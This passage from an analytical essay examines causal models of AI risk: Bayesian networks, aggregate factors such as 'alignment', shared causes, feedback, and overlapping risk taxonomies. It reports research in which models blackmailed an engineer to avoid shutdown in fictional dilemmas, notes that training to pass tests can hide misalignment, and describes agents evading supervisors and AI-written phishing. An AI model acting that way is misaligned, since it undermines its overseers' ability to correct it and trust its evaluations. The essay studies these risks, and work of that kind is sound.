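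Meyer also shows how one could use such a network to judge a policy. In the example, a misaligned system has a 70% chance of being deployed, and mandatory safety certification cuts this to between 10% and 20%. The risk of existential catastrophe then falls from about 5% to about 1.2%. The arithmetic is roughly right if catastrophe requires deployment and nothing else changes. But the effectiveness of certification is an assumption borrowed from other industries, and certification might change other variables too. For example, if developers trained their systems to pass the test, the systems that passed could be better at hiding their faults.

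### A network for a cyber risk threshold

A narrower network might be easier to fill in. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose one for deciding when AI makes cyberattacks intolerably dangerous. Their sample threshold is crossed when a model's knowledge, use of tools and ease of access change attackers' methods so much that defenders can't keep up, or when cyber threats as a whole change rapidly or dramatically.

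They break this statement into elements, the elements into variables, and each variable into a few possible states. For example, one variable might be the quality of AI-written attack code, with "expert-level" as one of its states. The final variable is the threshold itself, with states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable". The network outputs a probability for each state, which changes as evidence comes in.

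Their case study is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. A diagram connects attackers' resources, such as an AI system's command of language, and defences, such as email filters, to whether an employee opens a malicious email. Jackson and colleagues present the diagram as a demonstration of the method. They don't fill in any probabilities, but they list evidence that could be used to estimate them.

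Some of that evidence shows why the diagram should include both attackers and defenders. In one experiment, 54% of people clicked on a link in a fully automated, personalised message, about as many as for messages by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. If the messages that escaped such a filter were as persuasive as the rest, an AI-written message would have about a 1.5% chance of getting a click (0.0275 × 0.54), well below the 12% for an ordinary message with no filter. Testing only the attacker's AI would miss this reduction, and so would testing only the filter, because the benefit depends on how many organisations install one.

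Murray and colleagues start from particular attackers, targets and steps, whereas Jackson and colleagues start from the structure of the whole system, partly because they think evaluators can easily choose the wrong scenarios. Many company thresholds describe spectacular attacks, such as an AI system breaking into a fully patched corporate network unaided. These attacks require several advances at once, and an evaluator who watches only for them might overlook steady improvements in common techniques. A variable such as the quality of AI-written messages can affect many scenarios, so evaluators can start tracking it before they work out each attack in detail.

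With a model of the whole system, modellers can also vary one input at a time to see which capability would do the most to push the risk over the threshold, or which defence would reduce it most. They can enter a bad outcome and work backwards to its most likely causes. They can use a detailed attack chain for similar analyses, but only of the attack it describes.

The drawback is that the result is further from anything observable. A predicted number of ransomware attacks can be compared with the actual number, but "a 12% chance that the risk is intolerable" is hard to check, and somebody still has to decide whether 12% is too high. Jackson and colleagues accept that society has to decide what is intolerable, and that no suitable data exist for validating the whole network. They suggest partial tests instead, such as giving a network only the data from before a known incident and checking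 whether it predicts what happened next. A suitable incident would be the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work.

### Large diagrams and thin evidence

The errors in AMTAIR's output illustrate a common objection to such networks, that a large diagram full of decimals can look more certain than it is. Meyer replies in *Discussion* that words such as "highly likely" conceal the same guesses, and that modellers can give ranges instead of single numbers and state the assumptions behind them. Ranges address the false precision of decimals, but they don't account for a missing arrow. A modeller who left out the arrow from the race to the break-in could put reasonable ranges on everything else and still overstate the value of fixing gaming. In their later workshop review, Jackson and colleagues favour building several models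 with different structures and looking for conclusions that hold in all of them. Standard networks also can't contain feedback loops, so they miss some of what happens however the arrows are drawn.

Meyer also replies that many of the numbers don't have to be precise. In the simple chain, if the chance of gaming during a race is 40% instead of 60%, the overall chance of a break-in falls from 15% to 12.5%. If the chance of a break-in without gaming is 10% instead of 5%, the overall chance rises from 15% to 18%. The second error is smaller but changes the result more, so a modeller should spend the research budget on that number first.

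The tables are harder to fill in, because each two-valued parent doubles a table's size. A two-valued variable with seven such parents needs 128 (2⁷) probabilities, and evaluators can measure few of them. A company might know how often its staff open phishing emails, but not how often they do so when the email is AI-written, the filter is out of date, the training is recent and the sender appears to be their manager.

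Jackson and colleagues would fill such gaps with expert judgement and treat an expert's confidence as a number of past observations. Suppose an expert estimates that an attack succeeds 20% of the time, with confidence worth 10 observations. If 30 real tests then produce 12 successes, the combined estimate is (2 + 12) ÷ (10 + 30), or 35%. They point out that Bayesian networks have proved useful in other fields with little data, such as ship collisions and chains of accidents at chemical plants. Those examples are only partly reassuring, since engineers know a good deal about how a fire spreads from one tank to the next. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a standard way to turn an AI test result into a probability for a network.

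Modellers can also reduce the number of entries by grouping the parents. If four of the seven describe the attacker and three describe the defender, they can add one variable that sums up the attack and another that sums up the defence. The tables then need 16 + 8 + 4 = 28 probabilities instead of 128. But this works only if the original variables affect the outcome solely through the two summaries. Two attackers with the same rating would have to pose the same danger to every defender with a given rating, even if one attacker is good at writing emails, the other is good at finding software flaws, and one of the defenders has excellent email filters but unpatched servers.

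## Whether an aggregate factor can be treated as a cause

A modeller who replaces four facts about an attacker with one rating creates a small aggregate. Analysts who start from aggregate factors make the same kind of simplification on a much larger scale. One root factor in the AI Transition Model, for example, is "misalignment potential". If this factor is a cause in the ordinary sense, reducing it by a tenth should change the risk of an AI takeover by a definite amount. There may be no such amount, because a variable this broad can fall by a tenth in many ways, and these may affect the risk differently.

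### Two kinds of cholesterol

Doctors used to think that total blood cholesterol was an important cause of heart disease. The total includes LDL, which promotes the disease, and HDL, which protects against it. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) recounts that raising total cholesterol through diet led to less heart disease in some experiments and more in others. Both results could be correct if the diets in the first group mainly raised HDL and those in the second mainly raised LDL.

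Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, work through a simplified version with invented numbers.

| LDL | HDL | Total | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| Low | High | Medium | 10% |
| High | Low | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

If a doctor sets a patient's total cholesterol to "medium", the chance of heart disease could be 10% or 80%, depending on whether the patient ends up with high HDL or high LDL. In the example population, 40% of people have high LDL, 20% have high HDL, and about 48% have heart disease. Setting everyone's total to medium could therefore prevent most cases or cause many more. Among people whose total is already medium, 61% have the disease, because most of them have high LDL, but neither intervention would produce that rate.

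This is an *ambiguous intervention*, a change to an aggregate that people can make in several ways with different effects. Spirtes and Scheines consider how an analyst could honestly report the effect of a medium total. The analyst could give the whole range, average over it using a guess about how people will make the change, or say that the question has no answer yet, but giving 10% alone would be misleading.

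A randomised trial would give this kind of misleading answer. Randomisation makes the two groups of patients alike before treatment starts, but it does not affect which kind of cholesterol the treatment changes. A trial of one diet would yield a single estimate, and doctors could not tell from the data that another diet that changed total cholesterol by the same amount might have the opposite effect.

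### A worked case for AI

Suppose, for illustration, that misalignment potential is the average of two quantities on a scale from 0 to 1. One, *a*, measures how much a company's agents cheat on graded tasks. The other, *b*, measures how much they evade the people who supervise them. The chance of a serious incident in a year is

risk = 0.1a + 0.5b.

If both quantities start at 0.5, the factor is 0.5 and the risk is 0.30. The company then lowers the factor by 0.1.

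| How the factor falls by 0.1 | New a | New b | New risk | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only cheating falls | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| Both fall equally | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 | −0.06 |
| Only evasion falls | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Cheating falls by 0.3 and evasion rises by 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.32 | +0.02 |

Lowering the factor by 0.1 can cut the risk by 0.02 or by 0.1. The risk can also rise, as in the last row. That could happen if the company punished every case of cheating it caught and some agents learned to avoid getting caught. Lowering the factor by 0.1 therefore has no single effect on the risk, and missing data isn't the reason, since the analyst in this example knows the formula exactly.

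The ambiguity disappears if the company reduces the factor to zero. Neither quantity can be negative, so their average is zero only if both are. Ord's imaginary button avoids the ambiguity because it removes a risk factor completely. But real policies only reduce factors partway, so the ambiguity remains.

### When an aggregate does behave as a cause

An aggregate has a definite effect if all its parts matter equally. If the risk in the example were 0.3a + 0.3b, every way of lowering the average by 0.1 would cut the risk by 0.06. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026) call the general condition *proportional aggregation*, meaning that each part's effect is proportional to its weight in the total. The total then screens off its parts from the outcome, which is what the modeller with the attacker's rating needed. Tsao and colleagues consider the condition very strong.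 For years of schooling, it would mean that extra time in kindergarten raises later wages as much as the same extra time in high school.

An aggregate whose parts have unequal effects can still have a definite effect if people can change it in only one way. If every available method lowers cheating and evasion by the same amount, a fall of 0.1 in the factor always cuts the risk by 0.06. If every method lowers evasion three times as much as cheating, the same fall always cuts the risk by 0.08. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (Huang, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for averages over geographical areas, in systems where the effects simply add up. Setting the average always has a definite effect if people can only shift every part by the same amount, but if they can change the parts in any way they like, it has one only when all the parts have equal effects.

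As Tsao and colleagues point out, every causal claim about an aggregate therefore depends on a rule for how the parts move, even if the rule is unstated. Someone who claims that "reducing misalignment potential by a tenth cuts the risk by 6 points" has assumed the rule in one of the table's rows.

Rubenstein and colleagues give a more general test, which compares two ways of predicting what an intervention will do to a set of aggregates. An analyst can work out what happens to every part and then add up the results, or use a simpler model that contains only the aggregates. The simpler model is consistent with the detailed one if both methods always give the same prediction, including when a second intervention follows the first. Total cholesterol fails this test, but temperature and pressure pass it. An engineer who heats a sealed tank can predict the pressure without tracking its molecules.

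A model that is consistent for one set of interventions can fail when it has to cover another one as well. Whether it is consistent also depends on the outcome. Suppose that one kind of software flaw causes three incidents at banks and one at hospitals, while another kind causes one at banks and three at hospitals. Every flaw causes four incidents, so the number of flaws determines the total number of incidents, but not how many happen at hospitals. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averages work in cases like this, where each cause has the same total effect but affects individual targets differently.

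Analysts can also build an aggregate to pass the test. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2016) presents a method that sorts detailed states by their effects. Two states belong to the same *causal class* if they have the same effects, and the broad variable records only the class. The paper demonstrates the method with a simulated experiment in which neurons respond to pictures. A horizontal bar tends to set off a pulse of activity, and a vertical bar a steady rhythm. A program given 10,000 noisy pictures and the responses to them recovered the four classes: horizontal bar, vertical bar, both and neither. Thousands of different pictures contain a horizontal bar, but "show a horizontal bar" is still a well-defined intervention because it makes no difference which of them the experimenter picks.

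In the AI example, an agent with a = 0.5 and b = 0.3 is in the same class as one with a = 0 and b = 0.4, because both have a risk of 0.20. An index that weights evasion five times as heavily as cheating gives both agents the same value, but the simple average does not. Lowering the weighted index by 0.1 always cuts the risk by 0.06.

The drawback is that somebody has to know how cheating and evasion affect the risk before choosing the weights. The index is also tailored to one outcome. If the company instead wants to predict how much of its customers' time the agents waste, cheating might matter more than evasion, and these weights would be wrong. A root factor with arrows to three scenarios would need the same relative weights to be right for all three, which seems unlikely for anything as varied as misalignment.

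### Why people use aggregates anyway

Rejecting every aggregate that fails these tests would mean giving up a lot of useful research. Economists study the effects of years of schooling, crime rates and the share of immigrants in a neighbourhood, all of which combine very different things. These aggregates are often the only data available. They can also predict well if people keep changing them in the usual way. When a government raises the school leaving age, most of the extra schooling is another year at the same kind of school, so the results of earlier reforms are a fair guide to the next one. Rubenstein and colleagues leave approximate consistency to later work but suggest that a slightly inaccurate model with few variables may be preferable to an accurate, complicated one.

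Treating an aggregate factor as a cause can produce large errors, even in a well-run study. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (Caetano, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) examines research on how children's skills depend on the time they spend on "enrichment", which includes homework, music lessons and sports. Suppose homework adds five points to a child's score, and music and sports add one point each. A child who does music and sports does one more activity than a child who only does homework, but scores three points lower. A researcher who counted activities might conclude from this pair that enrichment is harmful, even though every activity raises scores.

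Caetano and colleagues call a comparison *incongruent* when the total rises while at least one part falls. Randomly assigning children to activities doesn't eliminate such comparisons, and they become more common as the number of parts grows. In their data, incongruent comparisons made up at least 30 to 40% of the weight in some estimates of the effect of extra enrichment time. Leaving them out roughly doubled the size of the estimated effects, but doing so requires data on each activity, which researchers often don't have.

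Tsao and colleagues show how far a policy's effect can be from a correct estimate based on past data. In one of their simulations, an aggregate has two parts, which raise the outcome by 1 and 2 per unit. Economists often estimate a variable's effect using an outside influence that shifts it. Here that influence shifts both parts equally, so the estimate is 1.5 per unit of the total. But the effect of a policy that raises the total by one unit ranges from 0 to 4, depending on how much it raises or lowers each part. The estimate of 1.5 is right only if the policy also shifts both parts equally.

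Another problem with group averages is that the results depend on where the group boundaries are drawn. In a simulation by Huang, two quantities have a correlation of 0.35 across 400 small areas. Grouping those areas into 20 connected zones gives correlations from −0.95 to 1.00, depending on the boundaries.

For some aggregates, it is unclear what would count as an intervention. In *Phenomenological Causality*, Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) ask which policies are interventions on gross national product in a study of its effect on employment. A government that hires 100,000 people raises national product, but it also raises employment directly. An economist already needs a view of what causes what to call only some policies "interventions on national product". Janzing and Garrido Mejia propose to avoid this circularity by listing the elementary actions that people can take, then defining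 causes relative to that list.

The practical defence of aggregates is therefore strongest for policies that resemble past ones. It is reasonable for school reform, where governments have more than a century of experience. Many proposed AI policies are new, as are the training methods, so an analyst has little reason to assume that the next method will change the parts of an aggregate in the same proportions as the last one did.

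### A single variable called "alignment"

People often treat a model's alignment as one quantity, as when they call a new model "more aligned" than the previous one. Some evidence supports this. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as protecting users' privacy, admitting uncertainty and accepting correction. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others. A single factor accounted for 60.2% of the variation in scores, and the next largest for 7.8%. Petrova and Burden liken it to the general factor in human intelligence tests, and suggest that training a model in one respect may improve it in others. Scores on self-preservation, however, barely correlated with the rest.

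However, this evidence comes from comparing finished models, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the factor. A company that invests heavily in safety probably trains its models to be honest, to protect privacy and to accept correction. The scores would then rise together even if training in one area had no effect on the others, a possibility Petrova and Burden acknowledge. More capable models also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.72 between the general factor and an index of capability. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, raises a similar question in psychology, namely whether familiar traits such as extraversion are really mixtures of different traits.

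A narrower aggregate may be easier to treat as a cause. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports that models' refusals of harmful requests follow a single dimension across many kinds of harm. It also cites research on models' internal workings that traces refusal to a single direction in their activity. If that is right, different ways of making a model refuse more may all act through the same mechanism. Even so, the same model can be safer in one language than in another. Claude and GPT models were safest in English, while Grok and DeepSeek models were less safe in English than in other languages.

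To learn what setting a trait does, researchers have to change it and see what else changes. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) did this for 24 traits, including cooperation, power-seeking and spitefulness. They raised one trait at a time and then measured all the others. They raised each trait in up to four ways: instructing the model, showing it eight examples, training it on 50 examples, and rewarding it for displaying the trait.

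The side effects depended on the training method. The side effects of training on examples and training by reward had a correlation of only 0.42, even though the target traits were the same. When Hunter and colleagues used the same method on different models, the correlations were higher, at 0.71 for training on examples and 0.63 for reward. They ran each combination only once, so chance differences between runs probably lowered all three correlations, but chance would not obviously lower the correlation between methods more than the correlations between models. Training models on examples of cooperation also made them more willing to comply with harmful requests, so an average of "good traits" could rise while a dangerous trait got worse.

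*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's own safety work. The company had found that its models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on a test with three such dilemmas. The researchers tried several kinds of extra training. The table gives the amount of text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

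| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations in which it advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two rows show equally good results on the test. But Anthropic also runs a broader automated audit, which looks for misbehaviour in other situations. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in such audits, whereas the model trained to give advice did best on Anthropic's audit. The same pattern appeared in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was trained on similar dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the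 later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

The two methods are like two diets that lower total cholesterol by the same amount. A risk modeller who used the test score to measure alignment would have credited both with the same reduction in risk. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

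The results are consistent with alignment being a single quantity. Training on the test may have left alignment unchanged and only made one measure of it unreliable, much as holding a match to a thermometer raises the reading without warming the room. Some of the results support this view, since other training did carry over to situations it had not covered. When the researchers trained a model on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. But defending the view this way requires some means of telling a change in alignment from a change in the measurement. The obvious way is to check many behaviours that the training did not target, and Hunter and colleagues found that these do not all change together.

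The type of training alone also doesn't determine how far the benefits carry over. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, also from 2026, researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the aligned action and another on documents about AIs that choose the misaligned one. The copies differed as expected on questions close to those documents, but not consistently in more realistic conversations. In tasks where the model acted as an agent, neither was distinguishable on average from a copy without such training.

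These findings don't contradict Anthropic's, because the documents, the models and the later training all differed. For example, Anthropic's documents explained the reasons for good behaviour, and OpenAI left out safety training after the documents to isolate their effect. But the findings mean that "train the model on documents about good AIs" is an ambiguous intervention. A model's earlier training matters too. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical alignment training can end up with different values if they were first trained on different descriptions of how they should behave.

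A single alignment score can therefore be a fair summary of how models compare, particularly when companies have trained them in similar ways, but it is a poor variable to set in a causal model. A modeller who wants to predict the effect of a new safety measure should at least separate behaviour in situations that the training covered from behaviour in situations it did not. Alternatively, the modeller could make the training method a separate variable, with an arrow to each behaviour that matters. Cheating on graded tasks would need its own arrow, since Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods prevent a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

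### Finding out whether a factor is usable

A company can test whether treating an aggregate factor like alignment as a single cause is accurate enough for its purposes. It would list the methods it might actually use to improve the factor, improve the factor by the same amount with each one, and count incidents in situations that none of the methods had targeted. If three methods each raise the score by 10 points and prevent 5.5, 6 and 6.5 incidents per 1,000 runs, a single arrow from the factor to incidents is accurate enough for the risk model. If they prevent 2, 6 and 10 incidents, the company should split the factor into parts and test again. It would also need to repeat each method several times, because results vary even with the same method, and check whether any part of the factor got worse while the average improved.

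How much variation between methods is acceptable depends on the decision. For example, the methods might prevent between 2 and 10 incidents per 1,000 runs. If preventing one is enough to justify the safeguard's cost, any of the methods will do, but if it takes five, the company needs to know which method it will use.

Passing the test shows that a factor can be treated as a cause only for the methods the company tried and the outcome it measured. A new training method could change the factor's parts in different proportions, so the company would have to test that method too.

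Nobody can run a controlled experiment on rivalry between great powers. Historians could compare periods when rivalry eased for different reasons, such as a treaty or the economic collapse of one side, and ask whether dangerous incidents became rarer in each. But there are few such periods, and they differ in many other ways. An analyst who can't narrow down the effect can still report a range, as Spirtes and Scheines suggest for cholesterol.

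The analyst can also leave the factor out and model the policies themselves. Janzing and Garrido Mejia compare this to studying a machine by turning its external knobs and recording what happens, without asking how the parts inside affect one another. They object that this gives up on understanding the machine. That loss matters to a researcher who wants to explain why rivalry is dangerous, but it matters less to a government choosing between a treaty and a tax on computing power, because the government can adopt either policy but cannot set "rivalry" directly.

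## Whether the layers can be kept apart: shared causes, feedback and double counting

A government that models a treaty and a tax on computing power separately still has to decide which part of the causal process each one affects. This looks easy in a layered diagram because each layer acts only on the next, so an analyst can study one layer at a time and then combine the results.

This works only under some strong assumptions. Factors must reach outcomes only through scenarios. In the language of causal networks, the scenario must screen off the factor from the outcome:

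P(outcome | scenario, factor) = P(outcome | scenario).

If the layers can be kept apart, then once an analyst knows that an AI agent has shut down a power grid, learning how closely the regulator supervised the grid's operator should not change the estimate of how many people die. Influence must also run only from factors towards outcomes. Within a layer, no event can fall under two items, and an analyst must be able to estimate each item without looking at the others. These assumptions all fail in ordinary cases, though sometimes the error is too small to matter.

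### Failures with a shared cause

Two distinct scenarios can be linked because the same factor affects both. Suppose a company uses AI agents in finance and engineering. This year, an agent in finance might make unauthorised payments, and an agent in engineering might leak customers' data. The company's oversight is weak with probability 0.5. Each failure has probability 0.4 if oversight is weak and 0.02 if it is not, and nothing else links them.

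Each failure then has probability (0.5 × 0.4) + (0.5 × 0.02) = 0.21. Both occur with probability (0.5 × 0.4²) + (0.5 × 0.02²) = 0.080. Suppose two analysts each correctly estimate the probability of one failure as 0.21, and a manager combines their figures without knowing about the shared cause.

| | Correct | If the manager assumes independence | If the manager adds the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both failures occur | 0.080 | 0.044 | |
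| At least one occurs | 0.340 | 0.376 | 0.42 |

Assuming independence makes the estimated probability of both failures too low and that of at least one failure too high. Among 100 such companies, there would be 42 failures on average, whether or not the failures were independent. Because the shared cause concentrates failures in companies with weak oversight, they fall on 34 companies, eight of which suffer both. If the failures were independent, they would fall on about 38 companies, and only about four would suffer both. Adding the two probabilities to estimate the chance of at least one failure assumes that no company suffers both.

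Assuming independence therefore overstates the risk when either failure is enough to cause the harm, and understates it when the harm requires both. Understating the risk is the more dangerous mistake because safety plans often rely on several safeguards not failing together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines this strategy, known as defence in depth, by comparing seven alignment techniques across seven ways they could fail. If all the techniques failed under the same conditions, using several would give no more protection than using one. With the failure probabilities in the example, the chance that three safeguards all fail is 3.2%, compared with 0.9% if they were independent.

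The errors grow as the list gets longer. For ten failures of this kind, adding the probabilities gives 2.1, which cannot be a probability. Assuming independence gives a 91% chance of at least one failure, but the correct figure is 59%.

Separate estimates also hide the best remedy, which is to strengthen oversight. If the company ensured strong oversight, the chance of at least one of the two original failures would drop from 34% to 4%. Eliminating one of them without changing oversight would still leave a 21% chance of the other. Shared causes can also be technical. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on the same AI models or infrastructure. For example, two hospitals with excellent, unconnected managers could still fail at the same time if they used the same model.

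### Modelling linked failures

An analyst may know that failures tend to occur together without knowing the cause. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) adapts methods from finance and engineering to this problem. The analyst splits a workflow into stages, gives each stage a distribution of possible losses, and substitutes a different distribution where AI takes over a stage. If there is little data on the AI version, the analyst can borrow a "lookalike" distribution from a similar technology, such as older warehouse robots, and add a small chance of an extreme failure. The analyst then revises the result as records accumulate.

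The next step is to link the stages. One tool is a *copula*, a function that describes how losses move together, separately from how large each one tends to be. The computer draws a percentile for each stage, making high percentiles tend to occur together, and looks up the loss at that percentile in the stage's distribution. Another tool is a *Markov chain*, in which a system moves between states such as normal operation, minor failure and major failure, and its current state determines the probability of each next state. With either tool, Monte Carlo simulation then gives a distribution of total losses.

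Perrier demonstrates both methods on an invented business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. The losses are in arbitrary units, and the two methods use different scales.

| Method | Stages using AI | Average loss | Loss exceeded in 5% of runs | Average loss in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copula | None | 13.0 | 42.8 | 50.5 |
| Copula | Warehouse | 10.9 | 37.8 | 44.8 |
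| Copula | All three | 11.8 | 30.6 | 63.1 |
| Markov chain | None | 39.6 | 91.4 | 129.8 |
| Markov chain | Warehouse | 40.4 | 127.6 | 165.6 |
| Markov chain | All three | 43.9 | 166.6 | 210.8 |

In the copula results, using AI everywhere gives the lowest figure for the loss exceeded in 5% of runs, but the highest average loss within those runs. A company that checked only the first measure would miss the rare disasters. In the Markov results, every measure gets worse as AI spreads. Perrier concludes that AI typically lowers average losses while adding rare, severe ones. Only the copula results fit that conclusion, because the average loss rises in the Markov results.

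The inputs are assumptions, including the small chance of extreme failure in the AI stages, so the results demonstrate the method but are little evidence about real warehouses. To measure how much of the danger comes from the links between stages, Perrier would need to run the same stages again without the links. The example also uses a Gaussian copula, in which the most extreme losses become almost independent of one another. An analyst who worries about all the stages failing at once should probably use another type, such as the t-copula, which Perrier also mentions.

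A copula can give the right totals without identifying what links the failures. In the oversight example, the two failures have a correlation of about 0.22, and an analyst could calculate 0.080 and 0.340 from that figure and the two separate probabilities. But the correlation doesn't show that stronger oversight would prevent both failures, or that the failures would no longer be correlated if every company had strong oversight. When analysts know the shared cause, it is better to include it in the diagram.

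### Factors that skip a layer

Screening off fails when a factor affects both whether a disaster starts and how it ends. Sienicki and Sienicki represent prevention and recovery as separate quantities but warn that this doesn't make their causes independent. The same institutions may support both, and preparations for recovery begin before anything has failed. For example, a health agency that inspects laboratories may also run the vaccination campaign after a leak.

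In the invented example below, institutions are equally likely to be strong or weak.

| Institutions | Chance that a disaster starts | Chance of no recovery if it does | Chance of permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Weak | 4% | 20% | 0.8% |

On average, the probability that a disaster starts is 3% and the probability of permanent loss is 0.45%, so 15% of disasters lead to permanent loss. In a strictly layered diagram, the analyst has to use that 15% for both strong and weak institutions, which gives a 0.3% chance of permanent loss with strong institutions and 0.6% with weak ones. The average is still 0.45%, so checking the total would not reveal the error. But the diagram implies that strengthening weak institutions would halve the risk, when doing so would actually cut the risk by seven-eighths.

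The simplest fix is to draw an arrow straight from the factor to the outcome. The analyst then needs a separate estimate of the outcome for each state of the factor, as in the table. Alternatively, the analyst could split the scenario into more detailed ones, so that "a pathogen escapes" becomes "a pathogen escapes and the authorities contain it within a month" and "a pathogen escapes and nobody contains it". If the scenario describes everything the institutions did, knowing how good they were doesn't change the estimate of the outcome.

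This keeps the layers separate, but the number of scenarios grows quickly. If five yes-or-no features of the response matter, one scenario becomes 32. The analyst also has to know which features to include. If the evidence shows only that countries with weak institutions recover less often, and nobody is sure why, the direct arrow from institutions to recovery better reflects what is known.

### Outcomes that become factors

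Outcomes also affect the earlier layers. Incidents lead governments to pass laws and companies to change their practices, as when OpenAI cut its research agents off from the live internet after the Medicare breach. Some effects make the next incident more likely. For example, AI-assisted fraud might leave a bank with less money to spend on security.

A Bayesian network can't contain such loops, but modellers can remove them by giving each variable a date. For example, the loop between oversight and incidents becomes a chain in which oversight in 2027 affects incidents in 2027, which affect oversight in 2028. Dates also settle some arguments about which layer an item belongs to. Loss of public trust, for instance, can be an outcome of this year's events and a factor in next year's.

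Suppose a company has a 50% chance of starting with weak oversight. One kind of incident has a 40% chance of occurring each year if oversight is weak and a 2% chance if it is strong. After an incident, a company with weak oversight has a 50% chance of strengthening it permanently, and nothing else changes.

| Year | Chance that oversight is weak | Chance of an incident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 21% |
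| 2 | 40% | 17% |
| 3 | 32% | 14% |
| 4 | 26% | 12% |
| 5 | 20% | 10% |

The expected number of incidents over the five years is 0.74. An analyst who ignored the feedback and multiplied the first year's 21% by five would get 1.05, which is about 40% too high.

Strong oversight might also lapse when nothing goes wrong. If it becomes weak again after one quiet year in five, the two effects almost cancel, and the expected number of incidents is 1.04. The analyst's figure of 1.05 would then be nearly right by luck, but the analyst could not find out that preventing the lapses would avoid 0.3 incidents over the period.

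Dated variables make a model much larger, since a network of 20 variables becomes one of 200 if the modeller repeats it for ten years. The modeller can save work by using the same probability tables every year, though a two-valued variable's table doubles in size if it also depends on the variable's own previous value. But the same tables are unlikely to hold for ten years in a field where systems, laws and attackers keep changing. The problems Perrier lists for future work include the amount of computing that large simulations require, the shortage of data on AI failures and the need for models whose probabilities change over time.

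The modeller also has to choose a time step. Companies can respond to an incident within weeks, so in a model with yearly steps the incident and the response may fall in the same year, which brings the loop back. Monthly steps would avoid this but require 120 copies of the network to cover a decade. It may be reasonable to leave feedback out of a short forecast. Murray and colleagues' cyberattack models, for example, assume that defenders don't react to AI, which is easier to justify over twelve months than over ten years.

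Adding a date to a vague variable does not make it measurable. Sienicki and Sienicki define a "capability–control gap" at time *t* as the capabilities of AI systems minus society's capacity to understand and restrain them. But they acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the formula is only shorthand. They add that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin of safety, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

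### Overlapping entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository

Shared causes and feedback link distinct events, but lists of risks also often contain two entries that describe the same event. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) presents a public database of risks taken from other people's lists. The database grew from about 770 entries in August 2024 to 1,725 entries from 74 documents in Version 4, released in December 2025 (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025).

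Slattery and colleagues found that some classifications in these documents described how, when or why a risk arises, while others described hazards and harms without exploring their causes. The team couldn't fit both kinds into one scheme, so it built two. The Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the result is intended, and whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

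Having two taxonomies is a sensible way to keep causes apart from effects, but the Domain Taxonomy still mixes all four layers.

| Subdomain | Nearest layer | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | Factor | 1% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Factor | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | Mechanism | 7% |
| Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | Scenario and outcome | 5% |
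| Environmental harm | Outcome | 4% |

Some subdomains are partly defined by their effects on others. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* includes a greater risk of developers releasing unsafe and error-prone systems in its definition of competitive dynamics, but it also has a separate subdomain for unreliable systems. Likewise, dangerous capabilities may cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or technical failures, all of which appear elsewhere in the taxonomy. If a company in a race released a model with strong hacking skills, and the model pursued a goal of its own and attacked a power grid, that single series of events would fit the first four rows of the table.

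The entries also overlap. The database counts both broad categories, such as "Privacy risks", and their subcategories. It also includes several lists by the same lead authors, including three from 2021, 2022 and 2023 by teams that Weidinger led at DeepMind. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks, such as AI-generated disinformation, span several domains, but they file each entry only under the most relevant one. The percentages therefore add up neatly, which makes the overlap harder to see.

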